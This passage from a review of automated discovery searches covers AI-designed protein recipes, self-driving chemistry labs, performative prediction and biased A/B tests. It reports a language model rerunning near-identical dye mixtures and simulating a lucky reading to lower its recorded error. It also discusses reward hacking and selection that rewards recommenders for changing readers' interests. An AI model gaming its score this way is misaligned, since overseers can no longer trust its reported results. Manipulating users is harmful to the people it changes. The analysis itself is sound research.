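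The table shows the previous record and the six best new recipes, here labelled A to F. The last column gives each recipe's cost per litre divided by its yield in the small wells.

| Recipe | Cost per gram, tubes | Yield in tubes (g/L) | Yield in larger wells (g/L) | Yield in small wells (g/L) | Cost per gram, small wells |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous record | $698 | 2.39 | Not available | About 0.25 | About $6,700 |
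| A | $422 | 3.04 | 0.66 | 0.29 | $4,400 |
| B | $425 | 3.01 | 0.86 | 0.33 | $3,900 |
| C | $430 | 3.04 | 1.52 | 0.72 | $1,800 |
| D | $446 | 2.92 | 1.31 | 0.49 | $2,700 |
| E | $466 | 2.77 | 1.28 | 0.78 | $1,700 |
| F | $470 | 2.75 | 2.00 | 0.53 | $2,400 |

Of the six recipes, recipe A ranked first in the tubes but had the lowest yield in the small wells. The score used to guide the search would have ranked recipe E first and recipe A last. The small-well results therefore poorly predicted how these six recipes would rank in tubes.

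The small-well scores may still have been a useful guide overall. The six recipes are in the table because they did well in at least one format, so any that scored poorly in the small wells had to score well in the tubes. This selection can make the two scores look opposed even if they agree across thousands of ordinary recipes. Testing a random sample of recipes in both formats would show how well the scores agree.

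Oxygen probably explains much of the difference. A reaction in a tube has about five times the surface area per unit of volume of one in a small well, so oxygen can enter more easily. The team also shook the tubes, while most of the small plates stood still under airtight foil seals. A search run in these plates can favour recipes that tolerate a lack of oxygen, even if this is no advantage in a tube.

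The ingredient spermidine may be an example. In round 5, recipes with spermidine had a median yield of 0.253 grams per litre in the small wells, compared with 0.131 for those without it. Yet A and B, the cheapest recipes in tubes, contain none. The round 5 comparison also doesn't prove that spermidine raised the yield, because GPT-5 may have combined it with other good ingredients. Adding it to half the wells of an otherwise identical recipe would be a better test.

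Which result matters depends on where people will use the recipe. The small wells were a proxy for someone who makes protein in tubes, but they are the real setting for a robotic laboratory that uses the same wells, and there $422 is far too low an estimate of the cost. Recipe C looks like the best compromise because it costs only 2% more than A in tubes and yields about two and a half times as much protein in the small wells.

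The measurements in tubes are also too noisy to establish that A is the best. Its yield has a standard deviation of 0.30 grams per litre over four tubes, or a standard error of about 5%, while the costs of A, B and C differ by only 2%. The small wells were even less consistent for some recipes. Eight wells of recipe E had a mean of 0.78 and a standard deviation of 0.58. Differences in incubation between plates could be one reason.

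### Twelve other proteins

A recipe that makes one protein cheaply may not work for others. Smith and colleagues tried recipe E on twelve more proteins. They could see six on a gel, a standard test that separates proteins by size, and they detected nine with a test that uses a small tag. Some may need their own recipes.

The test doesn't show whether recipe E is better than the old record for other proteins, because Smith and colleagues do not report making them with the old recipe. They also give no cost per gram for these proteins. The evidence for a cost reduction is therefore limited to the fluorescent protein, as OpenAI acknowledges.

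### Flawed plates and graded designs

Two of the 480 plates had serious design flaws that the team discovered only after running them. On one, GPT-5 changed the fixed volume of buffer to fit in more ingredients, and the wells ended up with more than 20 µL. The team then tightened the schema to prevent this. On the other, GPT-5 converted units incorrectly, so every well got only glucose and ribose from its list of ingredients, and none produced any protein.

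This is an error rate of 0.4% for plates that had already passed the schema. GPT-5's own error rate was higher, since the schema had rejected other designs. *Scientific American's AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* describes what may be the same buffer incident or a similar one, in which GPT-5 entered a negative volume of water. The schema allowed this, since 12 µL of ingredients and −1 µL of water add up to the required 11 µL, but the robots could not remove water that was never there.

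The team also tested whether a language model could tell good designs from bad ones before the robots made them. In rounds 0 to 2, a second model played the role of a senior scientist and graded each design and its justification. Rounds 3 and 4 used no grades. In round 5, the team graded GPT-5's reasoning against a list of criteria written by human experts.

The senior-scientist grades did not clearly predict the results. Some of the best recipes came from designs with low grades, and costs also fell in the two rounds without grading. Yields rose sharply in round 5, but GPT-5 also had more data by then, so the new criteria may not be the reason. Running some highly graded and some poorly graded designs in the same round would be a fairer test. Such grades were informative for Kuaishou's A/B Agent, but in this study they were not good enough to replace measuring the protein.

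### A contest on the same robots

Jewett also objected that the two teams had very different resources. Olsen and colleagues tested 1,231 recipes by hand, compared with about 30,000 in the robotic laboratory. With over 20 times as many trials, a search could find a better recipe even if its individual designs were no better.

Ginkgo responded by planning a contest in which people and OpenAI's agents would use the same robots. A Chinese news report by 张, *AI杀入科学家“主场”！OpenAI智能体将挑战人类蛋白质设计，原定“人机大战”临时改赛制*, gives the details. Jewett was going to face the agents alone in September 2026, but Ginkgo cancelled that match shortly before it was due to start and opened the contest to any scientist. The new version was scheduled to run from mid-October to the end of the year.

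The contestants design recipes for three proteins, starting with the same fluorescent one. They choose from Ginkgo's list of chemicals and may add up to ten others. For the later proteins, the judging also covers qualities such as correct folding, which matters for medicines. Otherwise, a recipe could score well by making plenty of protein in a useless shape.

Giving both sides the same robots removes one of the main differences between the earlier studies. A fair comparison of their designs would also require the same number of trials for each side. The contest still won't show how much reading the record paper helped GPT-5 in the original study, because GPT-5's recipes and those of Olsen and colleagues are now public.

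## Chemistry and materials laboratories in a closed loop

A self-driving laboratory chooses its own experiments, carries them out with robots and uses the results to choose the next ones. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King (2026) traces the design to Eve, a robot built to screen possible drugs. GPT-5 designed the protein recipes in Ginkgo's laboratory, but self-driving laboratories traditionally use a statistical method called Bayesian optimisation to choose experiments.

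A program usually has to convert the instrument's output, such as a spectrum, an X-ray pattern or a photograph, into a score, and any error in that conversion also affects which candidates the system tries next.

### Choosing the next experiment

Ginkgo's robots tested tens of thousands of recipes, but many chemistry laboratories can run only a few dozen experiments per search. Bayesian optimisation suits them because it learns from every result, good or bad. It fits a model to the results so far and uses it to predict the outcome of any untried experiment, along with the uncertainty of that prediction. The usual model, a Gaussian process, assumes that similar recipes give similar results.

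A common rule then picks the experiment x with the highest expected improvement,

EI(x) = E[max(0, f(x) − f_best)],

where f(x) is the uncertain result of the experiment and f_best is the best result so far. Suppose the best yield is 50%. The model predicts 51% for recipe A, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, and 48% for recipe B, with a standard deviation of 8. If the uncertainty follows a normal distribution, the expected improvement is 1.1 points for A and 2.3 for B. The method therefore tries B, although B has only a 40% chance of beating the current best. A bad result would cost one experiment, while a good one could be a large gain.

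Someone still has to define the search, connect the software to the robots and keep it running, which takes programming skills that many chemists lack. *La Agente Óptima* (Möller, Bai and colleagues, 2026) explains that some laboratories now use language models to propose experiments directly. These models are trained on a lot of published chemistry, so they do well on problems that resemble it. Bayesian optimisation is often better for unfamiliar chemistry, where the search has to rely mainly on new results.

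Möller and colleagues cite two studies that show the weaknesses of language models here. In a search for a catalyst with 25 adjustable quantities, Andrew Cooper's group found that a language model needed about an hour of reasoning, while human experts needed 34.7 hours. But the model tried only a narrow range of recipes and made errors that only people noticed. Both were allowed 160 experiments, and the experts found a more active catalyst.

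In the other study, Gupta and others randomly shuffled the measured results, and the language-model agents performed about as well as before. The agents' proposals came from prior knowledge, so the measurements had little influence on the search. Adding an explicit selection step of the kind used in Bayesian optimisation fixed this.

### Matching a dye mixture

In *A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories*, Qin, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches on the same robot. The task was to mix red, yellow and blue food colouring with water so that the mixture absorbed light like a target sample. The robot filled one well with 250 microlitres, and an instrument measured how strongly the liquid absorbed light at three wavelengths. The score was the distance between these three readings and the target's.

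Bayesian optimisation and a language model, Claude Opus 5, each made one attempt at each of three targets. The six campaigns each used 48 mixtures and took about four hours. Bayesian optimisation started with 12 random mixtures and chose the other 36 one at a time. Claude Opus 5 chose all 48 and could write code to analyse the results. Its prompt called the quantities x and y and did not mention dyes, so the model had to learn from the measurements.

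| Target | Mixtures needed, Bayesian optimisation | Mixtures needed, language model | Lowest error, Bayesian optimisation | Lowest error, language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 10 | 0.0055 | 0.0030 |
| 2 | 34 | 23 | 0.0040 | 0.0081 |
| 3 | No match in 48 | 11 | 0.0292 | 0.0100 |

A match means the readings agreed with the target within the instrument's stated accuracy. The language model reached a match first every time, although Bayesian optimisation ended with the lower error on target 2.

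Each method was run only once per target, so luck could explain part of the difference. The starting mixtures probably mattered too. The language model began with an equal mixture of all four liquids and then tried each liquid alone. It matched two of the targets before Bayesian optimisation had finished its random starting mixtures. Giving both methods the same starting mixtures would show how much of the advantage came from later choices.

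After the language model attributed the remaining error to noise, it kept repeating nearly identical mixtures. On target 3, it even ran simulations to find the best way to get a lucky reading. Repeating mixtures could lower the best recorded error without improving the recipe. The repeats don't affect the number of mixtures needed to reach a match, because the matches came earlier.

The score also did not capture a visible difference in colour. For target 2, the two methods' final mixtures had similar readings at the three wavelengths but looked different, so at most one of them can have matched the target's colour.

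### The A-Lab and its X-ray patterns

Identifying a solid material takes much more interpretation than comparing three readings. The A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, makes inorganic powders. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) gave it 58 target compounds that calculations had predicted to be stable or nearly so, and reported in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* that it made 41 of them in 17 days.

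For each target, the loop worked like this:

1. A model trained on published syntheses proposed up to five recipes, based on those for similar materials.
2. Robots mixed the starting powders, heated them in a furnace and ground up the product.
3. An instrument aimed X-rays at the powder and recorded the angles at which they scattered. Each kind of crystal produces its own pattern of peaks.
4. A neural network compared the pattern with simulated ones and estimated how much of the powder was the target. A second program checked this by Rietveld refinement, which adjusts a model of the crystals until its calculated pattern fits the measured one.
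5. If the target made up more than half of the powder, the A-Lab counted a success and moved on. Otherwise, an algorithm used the reactions observed so far and calculated energies to propose new recipes.

The selection score was therefore the estimated share of the target in the product. The A-Lab tried 355 recipes, and 37% of them produced their targets. Recipes based on published syntheses accounted for 35 of the 41 successes. Feedback from the X-ray results raised the yield of nine targets, including six that the first recipes had not produced at all.

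Soon after publication, the chemist Robert Palgrave of University College London criticised the analysis on X. He then joined Leslie Schoop's group at Princeton in a fuller study, *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials.

One objection from Leeman and colleagues is that two thirds of the A-Lab's claimed successes were probably disordered compounds that chemists already knew. In a disordered crystal, different elements are scattered at random over the same positions, as sodium and potassium are when their chlorides form a single crystal. The calculations behind the A-Lab's targets gave each element its own positions, because random arrangements are hard to compute. X-rays may not reveal the difference if the elements have similar numbers of electrons,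 because such elements scatter X-rays about equally.

They also found that the automated refinement often fitted the patterns badly, and that known compounds or mixtures of them explained some patterns better. A good fit to the expected material is weak evidence if nobody has checked whether a known material fits just as well.

Gerbrand Ceder, one of the A-Lab's leaders, replied in December 2023 with further data supporting the results. According to Chemistry World (2024), Ceder accepted that a person could do a better refinement but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve. Susan Latturner, a solid-state chemist who was not involved, called the approach very interesting but thought a knowledgeable person still needed to analyse the data.

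The A-Lab team has since corrected the paper. In *Author Correction* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2026), they explain that "new" meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. They removed one compound that had mistakenly been in the training data and re-analysed the patterns of the other 40 by hand, confirming 36 and finding four inconclusive. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) gives the amended result as 36 compounds from 57 targets, or 63%, down from the original 71%.

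The correction settles the question of novelty in the critics' favour, but the two sides still disagree about what many of the powders were. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as success. The A-Lab team accepted a disordered version of a target if it had the right crystal structure and overall composition. By that standard, making a known disordered compound is a successful synthesis, though not a discovery. Reviewers checked the new analysis, which makes the 36 more credible. But the analysis used the same X-ray patterns, so cases that X-rays can't distinguish remain unresolved.

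A misread pattern can also misdirect the search. If the software wrongly identifies the target in a sample, the A-Lab stops looking for a recipe that works. The A-Lab also uses a database of the reactions it has observed to skip recipes that seem redundant, which can eliminate up to 80% of the possible recipes for a target. A wrong entry could therefore rule out a good recipe.

### A failed measurement recorded as a bad result

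In La Agente Óptima, a language model sets up a search and writes the program that runs it. Bayesian optimisation normally picks the experiments, but the language model steps in when something goes wrong or the goal changes. Möller and colleagues tested it in two laboratory searches.

The first was for a mixture of ethanol and a detergent whose droplets would meet a surface at an angle of 65°. A robot made each mixture, and software measured the angle from a photograph of a droplet. When an experiment produced no angle, the search program recorded 180°, the worst possible value.

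This happened three times. One suggested mixture contained 60% ethanol, which the robot could not make from its stock solutions. The false 180° made ethanol look harmful, and the next eight suggestions all contained less than 20%. In the other two cases, the mixtures were fine but the measurement failed. These mixtures contained 30 to 36% ethanol, close to the best ones found so far, so the false values steered the search away from a promising region.

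A person found that the two measurements had failed because the light behind the droplet had moved slightly and the software could no longer trace the droplet's outline. The language model did not have this information during the search, but when it reviewed the results, it identified that the program was treating missing measurements as bad ones. It proposed repeating failed measurements up to twice and leaving them out if they still failed. With the operator's approval, it restarted the search from the 18 valid results.

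The best angle improved from 71.4° to 68.1°. For the last experiment, the language model itself chose the highest possible share of ethanol, which gave 67.8°. It concluded that these ingredients probably could not reach 65°. The model had caught a serious error in a program that another part of the same system had written.

### Doubling the yield of a reaction

The second search adjusted seven settings of a light-driven reaction, including the catalyst, the light intensity and the reaction time. The language model chose six varied experiments to start with, and the best yielded 30.0%. Bayesian optimisation then chose 14 experiments to balance the yield against a "green score", which rewarded using less material and light. This raised the best yield to 48.5%. The operator then changed the goal to yield alone, and the best of three more experiments reached 58.8%.

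Möller and colleagues compare this with an earlier search in which people directed the Bayesian optimisation.

| | Run by the language model | Directed by people |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments | 23 | 50 |
| Best yield | 58.8% | 70.9% |
| Experiments with no yield | 2 | 27 |

The language model's search cost 13% less, even with about $110 in model fees, mainly because it stopped after fewer experiments. At the same spending on consumables, the human-directed search had already reached a yield of 63.9%. People were therefore better at finding a high yield, although the language model's best recipes used less material, and taking the green score into account may have held its yield back.

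This search also showed how to check software that interprets measurements. The first experiment gave a yield of exactly zero, which could mean that the reaction had failed or that the software had missed the product. At the operator's request, the language model examined the raw spectrum. It found a strong signal from another substance but no real peak where the product's should have been, so the zero was probably correct.

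### Searches that never reach the bench

Many searches for molecules and materials avoid these problems by scoring candidates only on computed properties, mainly because this is faster. Google DeepMind's GNoME project predicted up to 2.2 million new stable crystals. At the A-Lab's rate of 58 targets in 17 days, trying to make them all would take about 1,800 years.

In an example of evolutionary search that Möller and colleagues describe briefly, Laplaza and others used a genetic algorithm to evolve ligands for a reaction that uses nickel. Ligands are the molecules attached to the metal atom in a catalyst. The fitness function was a "molecular volcano", which estimates a catalyst's activity from calculated energies, so a ligand could score highest without anyone making it.

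A system described as "closed loop" may not use a physical laboratory. *LLM-AutoSciLab* (Kabra, Abhyankar and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to a system that chooses experiments to uncover scientific laws, but all 57 of its chemistry tasks are simulated enzyme reactions.

A computed score can rank candidates well and still be wrong about the property that matters. Möller and colleagues also used La Agente Óptima to search 1,512 molecules for light emitters in which a normally positive gap between energy levels is negative. They used a calculation that needs little computing power and afterwards compared its results with published values. The calculation gave a good ranking of the molecules tested, but it did not reproduce the negative gaps, and the lowest value it found was +0.223 electronvolts. A chemist could use the ranking to decide which molecule to make first, but not to tell whether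 any of them has a negative gap.

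## When the environment reacts to the candidates

Viewers, advertisers and traders react to the candidates a search tries on them, whereas a chemical reaction does not change because other recipes were tried first. A candidate's score can therefore depend on how many people have it and for how long. A candidate may score well because it changes people or markets rather than because it serves them better. A small trial can also miss changes that appear only when everyone gets it.

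### Predictions that change what they predict

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) describes a bank that estimates each loan applicant's risk of default. A high estimate leads to a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Other predictions prevent what they forecast. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes a hospital that predicts which patients will soon return. The staff give those patients extra care and some of them stay well, so the prediction looks wrong even though it was useful.

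Machine learning normally assumes that data come from a fixed distribution. Perdomo and colleagues instead write D(θ) for the distribution that results from deploying a model with parameters θ. They judge the model by its performative risk,

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ),

where ℓ is the loss on a data point z. The parameters appear twice because the model makes the predictions and also influences the data.

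A model is stable if, on the data it produces, no other model would do better, so retraining on those data returns the same model. A model is optimal if it has the lowest performative risk, which is a model's risk on the data that it produces itself.

A coin example shows the difference between the stable model and the optimal one. A feature x is either +1 or −1. The model forecasts heads with probability 1/2 + θx, and the true probability is 1/2 + μx + εθx, where μ is the coin's own bias and ε is how strongly the forecast influences the coin. With squared error as the loss, the stable model has θ = μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal one has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). The table uses μ = 0.1, ε = 0.25 and x = +1.

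| Model | θ | Forecast of heads | True probability of heads | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0 | 50% | 60% | 0.2500 |
| After one retraining | 0.1 | 60% | 62.5% | 0.2350 |
| Stable | 0.133 | 63.3% | 63.3% | 0.2322 |
| Optimal | 0.2 | 70% | 65% | 0.2300 |

Each retraining sets θ to 0.1 plus a quarter of its previous value, so the model settles at 0.133, where the forecast is exactly right. The optimal model's forecast is 5 percentage points too high, but its error is still smaller because the exaggeration makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict.

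A model that influences its environment can still be both stable and optimal. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues, 2020) considers forecasts of travel time on a route that drivers avoid when the forecast is long. If the trip usually takes 30 minutes, rain adds 10, and each forecast minute above 30 shortens the trip by a quarter of a minute, then a rainy-day forecast of 38 minutes comes true (30 + 10 − 0.25 × 8 = 38). The stable model is also optimal here because the forecast changes the length of the trip but cannot make it more predictable, so exaggerating the forecast would not improve its accuracy.

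Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) prove in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that retraining can also lead to the worst possible model. In one version of their example, θ lies between −1 and 1, deploying θ produces the data point z = 0.75θ, and the loss is −θz + θ²/2. Deploying θ = 1 gives a loss of −0.25. On the resulting data, θ = 0.75 has a lower loss of −0.28, but deploying it changes the data and raises its loss to −0.14. Further retraining moves θ towards 0, where the loss after deployment is highest. They conclude that training has to account for how the model will change the data.

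This is hard in practice. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) explain in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a survey of the field, that checking whether a model is stable requires only the data it produces, but checking whether it is optimal requires comparing it with every other model on the data that each would produce. The basic theory also assumes that the environment reacts to each model as if it were the first, which is rarely true of people.

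### Small trials and full deployment

These papers are about prediction, so applying them to evolutionary search is an inference rather than a published result. Suppose the coin responds to the average forecast that people see, and everyone currently sees the stable model's forecast. If a search tries θ = 0.2 on 1% of the traffic, the average forecast hardly moves, and the probability of heads stays near 63%. The candidate's error is 0.2366, compared with 0.2322 for the existing model, so the search rejects it. If the search gave each candidate to everybody in turn, the same candidate would have an error of 0.2300 and win.

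A small trial scores a candidate mostly in a world shaped by the current system. The candidate gets little reward for changing things that people share, such as prices or the kinds of video that creators make, and the trial misses any harm or benefit from those changes. A search that deploys every candidate to everyone would measure these effects and could select candidates because of them.

Even in a 1% trial, a candidate can change a person's habits about as much as it would after a full launch, because that person may see it every day. For habits, the length of the trial and whether the same people stay in it therefore matter more than the share of traffic. YouTube's search tries candidates on only a slice of live traffic, so habits are probably easier for it to exploit. Wang and colleagues do not report testing whether the candidates changed viewers' interests.

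Repeated small trials can still gradually change the shared environment. If the search deploys each winner and tests new candidates against it, the process resembles retraining. In the coin example, it would end near the stable model, where small trials no longer find an improvement. Miller and colleagues' example shows that such a point is not necessarily good.

### Learners that were not supposed to plan ahead

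A news recommender that predicts clicks can become more accurate by learning to predict better or by driving away the readers who are hard to predict. Its designers want only the first. A training method can hide the incentive for the second, for example by rewarding the recommender only for its current prediction. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested whether an outer loop of evolutionary search would bring back the incentive to influence the environment in this way.

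Their simplest test is a prisoner's dilemma that a learner plays against its own previous move.

| Previous move | Reward for cooperating now | Reward for defecting now |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | 0 | 0.5 |
| Defected | −1 | −0.5 |

Defecting always adds 0.5 to the current reward and subtracts 1 from the next. A learner trained only on the current reward should therefore defect, which earns it −0.5 a round in the long run, while cooperating in every round would earn 0. Cooperation here stands for any behaviour that gives up some reward now to create easier conditions later.

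The outer loop was population-based training, a form of evolutionary search in which the candidates are learners that train in parallel. After a set number of steps, the software replaces the worst 20% with copies of learners from the best 20% and makes small random changes to the training settings. The software selected learners only by their reward in the last round.

The learners almost never cooperated without the outer loop, but large populations often did with it, and more so when selection was frequent. Cooperation appeared even when selection followed every step, so a longer time horizon cannot be the whole explanation. Krueger and colleagues suggest that selection also favors cooperators because a learner's successive actions are correlated. A learner that cooperates now has probably just cooperated, so it tends to score 0, while a habitual defector scores −0.5. Selection therefore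 copies the cooperator, even though the cooperator would have scored higher in that round by defecting.

The same thing could happen in a search over programs. Candidates don't have to plan ahead or represent the future, because selection keeps those that happen to have created good conditions for themselves. Removing the evolutionary loop does not always prevent this. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, settled on cooperating 80 to 90% of the time in three of five runs, although its settings gave future rewards no weight.

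Krueger and colleagues then built a toy news site. Showing readers an article increases their interest in its topic, and readers visit more often if they like what they see and less often if they don't. They trained 20 recommenders at a time, selected them for accuracy every 10 steps, and repeated the experiment 20 times. With selection, the recommenders became accurate sooner, the mix of readers changed faster, and readers' interests changed faster and further.

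Comparing recommenders at equal accuracy is more informative, since higher accuracy alone might change readers more. The recommenders with selection caused less change than those without it below about 60% accuracy and more change above that, which suggests that only fairly capable recommenders could exploit the effect. But Krueger and colleagues built the shifts into the site, so the experiment shows that selection can amplify such shifts but doesn't measure how large they are among real readers.

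The proposed remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every step, so a learner that makes its environment easier leaves the benefit to the next one and gains no advantage in selection. In the prisoner's dilemma, this reduced cooperation nearly to the level seen without selection, although small populations with very frequent selection still cooperated up to 20% of the time. It did not work well on the toy news site. Swapping would be harder still on a real platform, which has only one population of users. The platform could rotate candidates among groups of users, but those groups share news, prices and friends, so a candidate's effects on one group could reach the others.

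Feedback can have similar effects when nobody retrains the model. *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (Pan, Jones and colleagues, 2024) shows that when a language model's outputs affect the world, and those effects shape its later outputs, the model can cause harmful side effects as it pursues an objective. Searches that put live results into the next prompt create the same general kind of loop.

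### Test groups that compete for the same money

An A/B test assumes that the version one group gets doesn't affect the other group. When it does, statisticians call this interference. *Trustworthy Online Marketplace Experimentation with Budget-split Design*, by Liu, Mao and Kang of LinkedIn (2020), gives the example of an advertiser who has $100 and pays $20 each time a member sees the advertisement. The existing software already spends the whole $100. Better software can find more interested members, but it cannot make the advertiser spend more.

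An A/B test can still show a gain in revenue. If half the members get the new software and it wins three of the five advertisements, revenue is $60 in that group and $40 in the other. The new version appears to be 50% better, but the extra $10 came from the other group, and revenue after a full launch would still be $100.

Changes to bidding have the same problem. *A Practical Guide to Budget Pacing Algorithms in Digital Advertising* (2025) describes a test in which a more aggressive bidding strategy takes advertising slots from the control group. The new strategy then appears to use more of its budget than the old one, even if the old one would use all of its budget when running alone. A search that selected bidding strategies through such tests would tend to favour aggressive ones, whether or not they helped the market as a whole.

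Liu and colleagues compared ordinary tests with a better design in live marketplaces. They report "one to two times overestimation" of the effect, which could mean the measured effect was up to two or up to three times the true one. They had not seen interference make a loss look like a gain, though they consider it possible. The bias would not change how a search ranks candidates if it scaled every effect by the same factor, but it can change the ranking when some candidates gain more than others by taking from the control group.

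Their remedy splits each advertiser's budget as well as the members. Half the members and half of every budget form one market with the old software, and the other halves form a second market with the new software, so neither market can take money from the other. The design also detects smaller effects. If an effect were large enough for this design to detect 80% of the time, tests that assigned whole campaigns to one version would detect it 5% of the time in one marketplace and 12% in the other. Switching the entire market back and forth between versions would detect it about 5% of the time in both, which is no higher than the false-alarm rate.

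Budget splitting is harder to use when a search has many candidates. A hundred candidates tested at once would each get about 1% of every budget, and Liu and colleagues warn that a market can stop behaving like the original if its share of the budgets is too small. *Interference Among First-Price Pacing Equilibria* (2024) examines running tests in parallel in fairly separate submarkets instead. In 99 paired experiments, the results were mostly close to those from budget splitting, but some bias remained because some buyers operate in several submarkets.

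### Test groups that share training data

Recommenders learn from what users do, and both groups in an A/B test often add to the same training data. Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023) call the resulting error symbiosis bias in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*. They studied a large live recommender in a test that assigned whole countries to one version or the other. The new version showed people more recently published content.

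Viewers in some countries with the old version also began to watch more recent content. The increase was greater in countries where viewing had overlapped more with viewing in countries with the new version. This probably happened because the old version learned from data that the new version generated about which recent items people liked. The evidence is a correlation between countries, and Brennan and colleagues acknowledge that it is not fully rigorous.

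When the algorithms in an A/B test share data, the worse one can even win. For example, one recommender might always show the video with the best record so far, while another sometimes tries less proven ones. If a good video fails on its first showing, the first recommender may never show it again on its own. In an A/B test, the second recommender keeps trying the video, and the shared data show that people like it. The first recommender then starts showing it too, without having tested unproven videos itself. It wins the test, but if it were launched to everyone, no recommender would try unproven videos.

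Li, Wang and Wang (2025) prove a version of this in *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing*. They find that the test tends to pick the wrong algorithm when the worse one explores too little, but not when it explores too much. A search that scored recommenders this way could therefore gradually select against exploration.

They also propose a check that fits the usual practice of launching a new version in stages. If the average result across all users gets worse as the apparent winner receives more traffic, the test probably picked the wrong version.

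Training each version only on data from its own users, as YouTube's engineers have done, prevents the versions from sharing data, but it can introduce a new bias. Brennan and colleagues point out that each algorithm then has less data, and that this can hurt one more than the other, especially if the groups differ in size.

### Why a trading strategy earns less at scale

A backtest calculates what a trading strategy would have earned at past prices, which come from a market where nobody was using the strategy. In live trading, a large purchase pushes the price up while the buyer is still buying, an effect called market impact.

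The size of the effect follows a fairly regular pattern,

I = c × σ × √(Q/V),

where I is the relative price change, Q is the size of the order, V is the daily trading volume, σ is the daily volatility and c is a constant. Sato and Kanazawa (2024) tested this in *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?* with eight years of records from every trading account on the Tokyo Stock Exchange. Across all liquid stocks, the average exponent was 0.489, very close to a square root, and c averaged 0.84.

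A hypothetical strategy picks shares that then rise by 0.30% on average. The daily volume is $100 million and the volatility is 2%. If the price climbs along the square-root curve as the order is filled, the average extra cost is two thirds of the final price change. The table leaves out the cost of selling.

| Order | Price change | Average extra cost | Profit in a backtest without impact | Profit with impact |
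|---|---|---|---|---|
| $250,000 | 0.084% | 0.056% | $750 | $610 |
| $1 million | 0.168% | 0.112% | $3,000 | $1,880 |
| $4 million | 0.336% | 0.224% | $12,000 | $3,040 |
| $9 million | 0.504% | 0.336% | $27,000 | −$3,240 |

A search that scored profit without impact would choose the largest order, which loses money once impact is counted. The constant is uncertain. *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact* (2026) estimates it for Apple shares at 0.69, or 0.34 after a correction for bias. At 0.34, the costs in the table would be about 60% lower and the $9 million order would be profitable, but much less profitable than in the backtest.

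Kvasiuk, Li and colleagues (2026) include market impact in the selection score of *MadEvolve*, a language-model search for Bitcoin trading programs. They explain that a program tuned without it would systematically take positions that are too large. *GoAnt* (2026) reviews earlier evolutionary and language-model searches for trading signals and finds that none of them includes the cost of executing trades in the search itself.

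An impact formula estimates how the strategy's own orders change the price, but not how other traders respond. They may notice the same pattern or copy the strategy, which shrinks the opportunity. Kvasiuk and colleagues acknowledge that deploying a successful strategy erodes its advantage. *QuantaAlpha* (2026) tries to limit this crowding by restricting how complex and redundant its signals can be. It reports excess returns of 40% on one Chinese share index and 19% on the S&P 500 over four years, but restricting the signals cannot show how other traders would respond to them.

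Testing on a later period, as Kvasiuk and colleagues do with more than nine months of data, helps detect strategies that fit only the past. It doesn't show how the market would react to a strategy, because the later prices also come from a market in which the strategy wasn't trading. Trading with a small amount of real money would test whether orders go through at the expected prices, but it would provide little evidence about the effect of orders a hundred times as large.

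### Evidence from working discovery systems

The evidence for these effects comes from very different settings, and little of it comes from automated searches in use.

| Effect | Strongest evidence | Measured in a deployed discovery system? |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining settles on a model that is not the best | Proofs and constructed examples | No |
| Selection rewards changing users | Toy environments | No |
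| Test groups take money from each other | Live marketplaces | No |
| Test groups learn from each other's data | A live recommender, and proofs that the wrong version can win | No |
| Large orders move prices | Complete exchange records | No; MadEvolve models it in a simulator |

Interference and market impact are well enough established that anyone selecting candidates through live auctions or trades should expect them. The evidence that selection changes people is weaker. GPT-4o's sycophantic update shows that user approval can lead developers to release a bad model, but the model may have appealed to tastes users already had rather than changing them.

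The published accounts of live searches describe no test that would detect these effects, so the missing measurements are not good evidence that the effects are absent. One such test would return some users to the old version after several months with the new one, and compare them with similar users who had never left the old version. Both groups would be using the same product, so a lasting difference in their behaviour would suggest that the new version had changed the users who tried it.

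## What measured scores cost and why developers accept it

An ordinary measured score can take days or weeks to obtain, so searches that rely on these scores are already slow. Testing whether a new version has permanently changed its users would add months.

### Speed, noise and rounds of feedback

The table compares one search that uses a closed check with six that use measured scores. A round of feedback is a step in which earlier results influence the next candidates.

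| Search | Time per score | Trials | Noise | Rounds of feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FunSearch, closed check | Up to 20 minutes | About a million | None | Continuous |
| CompoundingKernel, GPU kernels | Seconds to minutes | Total not stated; over 1,000 agents at once | Not stated; Kernel-Smith kept it within 1% | 270 successive steps on one problem |
| AI-PROPELLER, code layout | About 3 minutes | 1,200 in 2.7 days | 0.02–0.04% between runs | 12 rewrites of the rule |
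| GPT-5, protein recipes | Usually 20 hours | About 29,500 in six months | 17% between identical wells | 6 |
| Ascend, web pages | About 15 days | 111 in 60 days | Half a point on a 5.6% conversion rate | 4 |
| A/B Agent, product ranking | 1 or 2 days | 5 in 8 days | Standard error of 1 to 2 points | 5 |
| YouTube, ranking models | Days to weeks | Roughly 100 a week, including an unknown number on live viewers | Standard error of about 0.015% | Not stated |

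Slow scores leave time for few rounds. With two-week live tests, 15 rounds would take 30 weeks.

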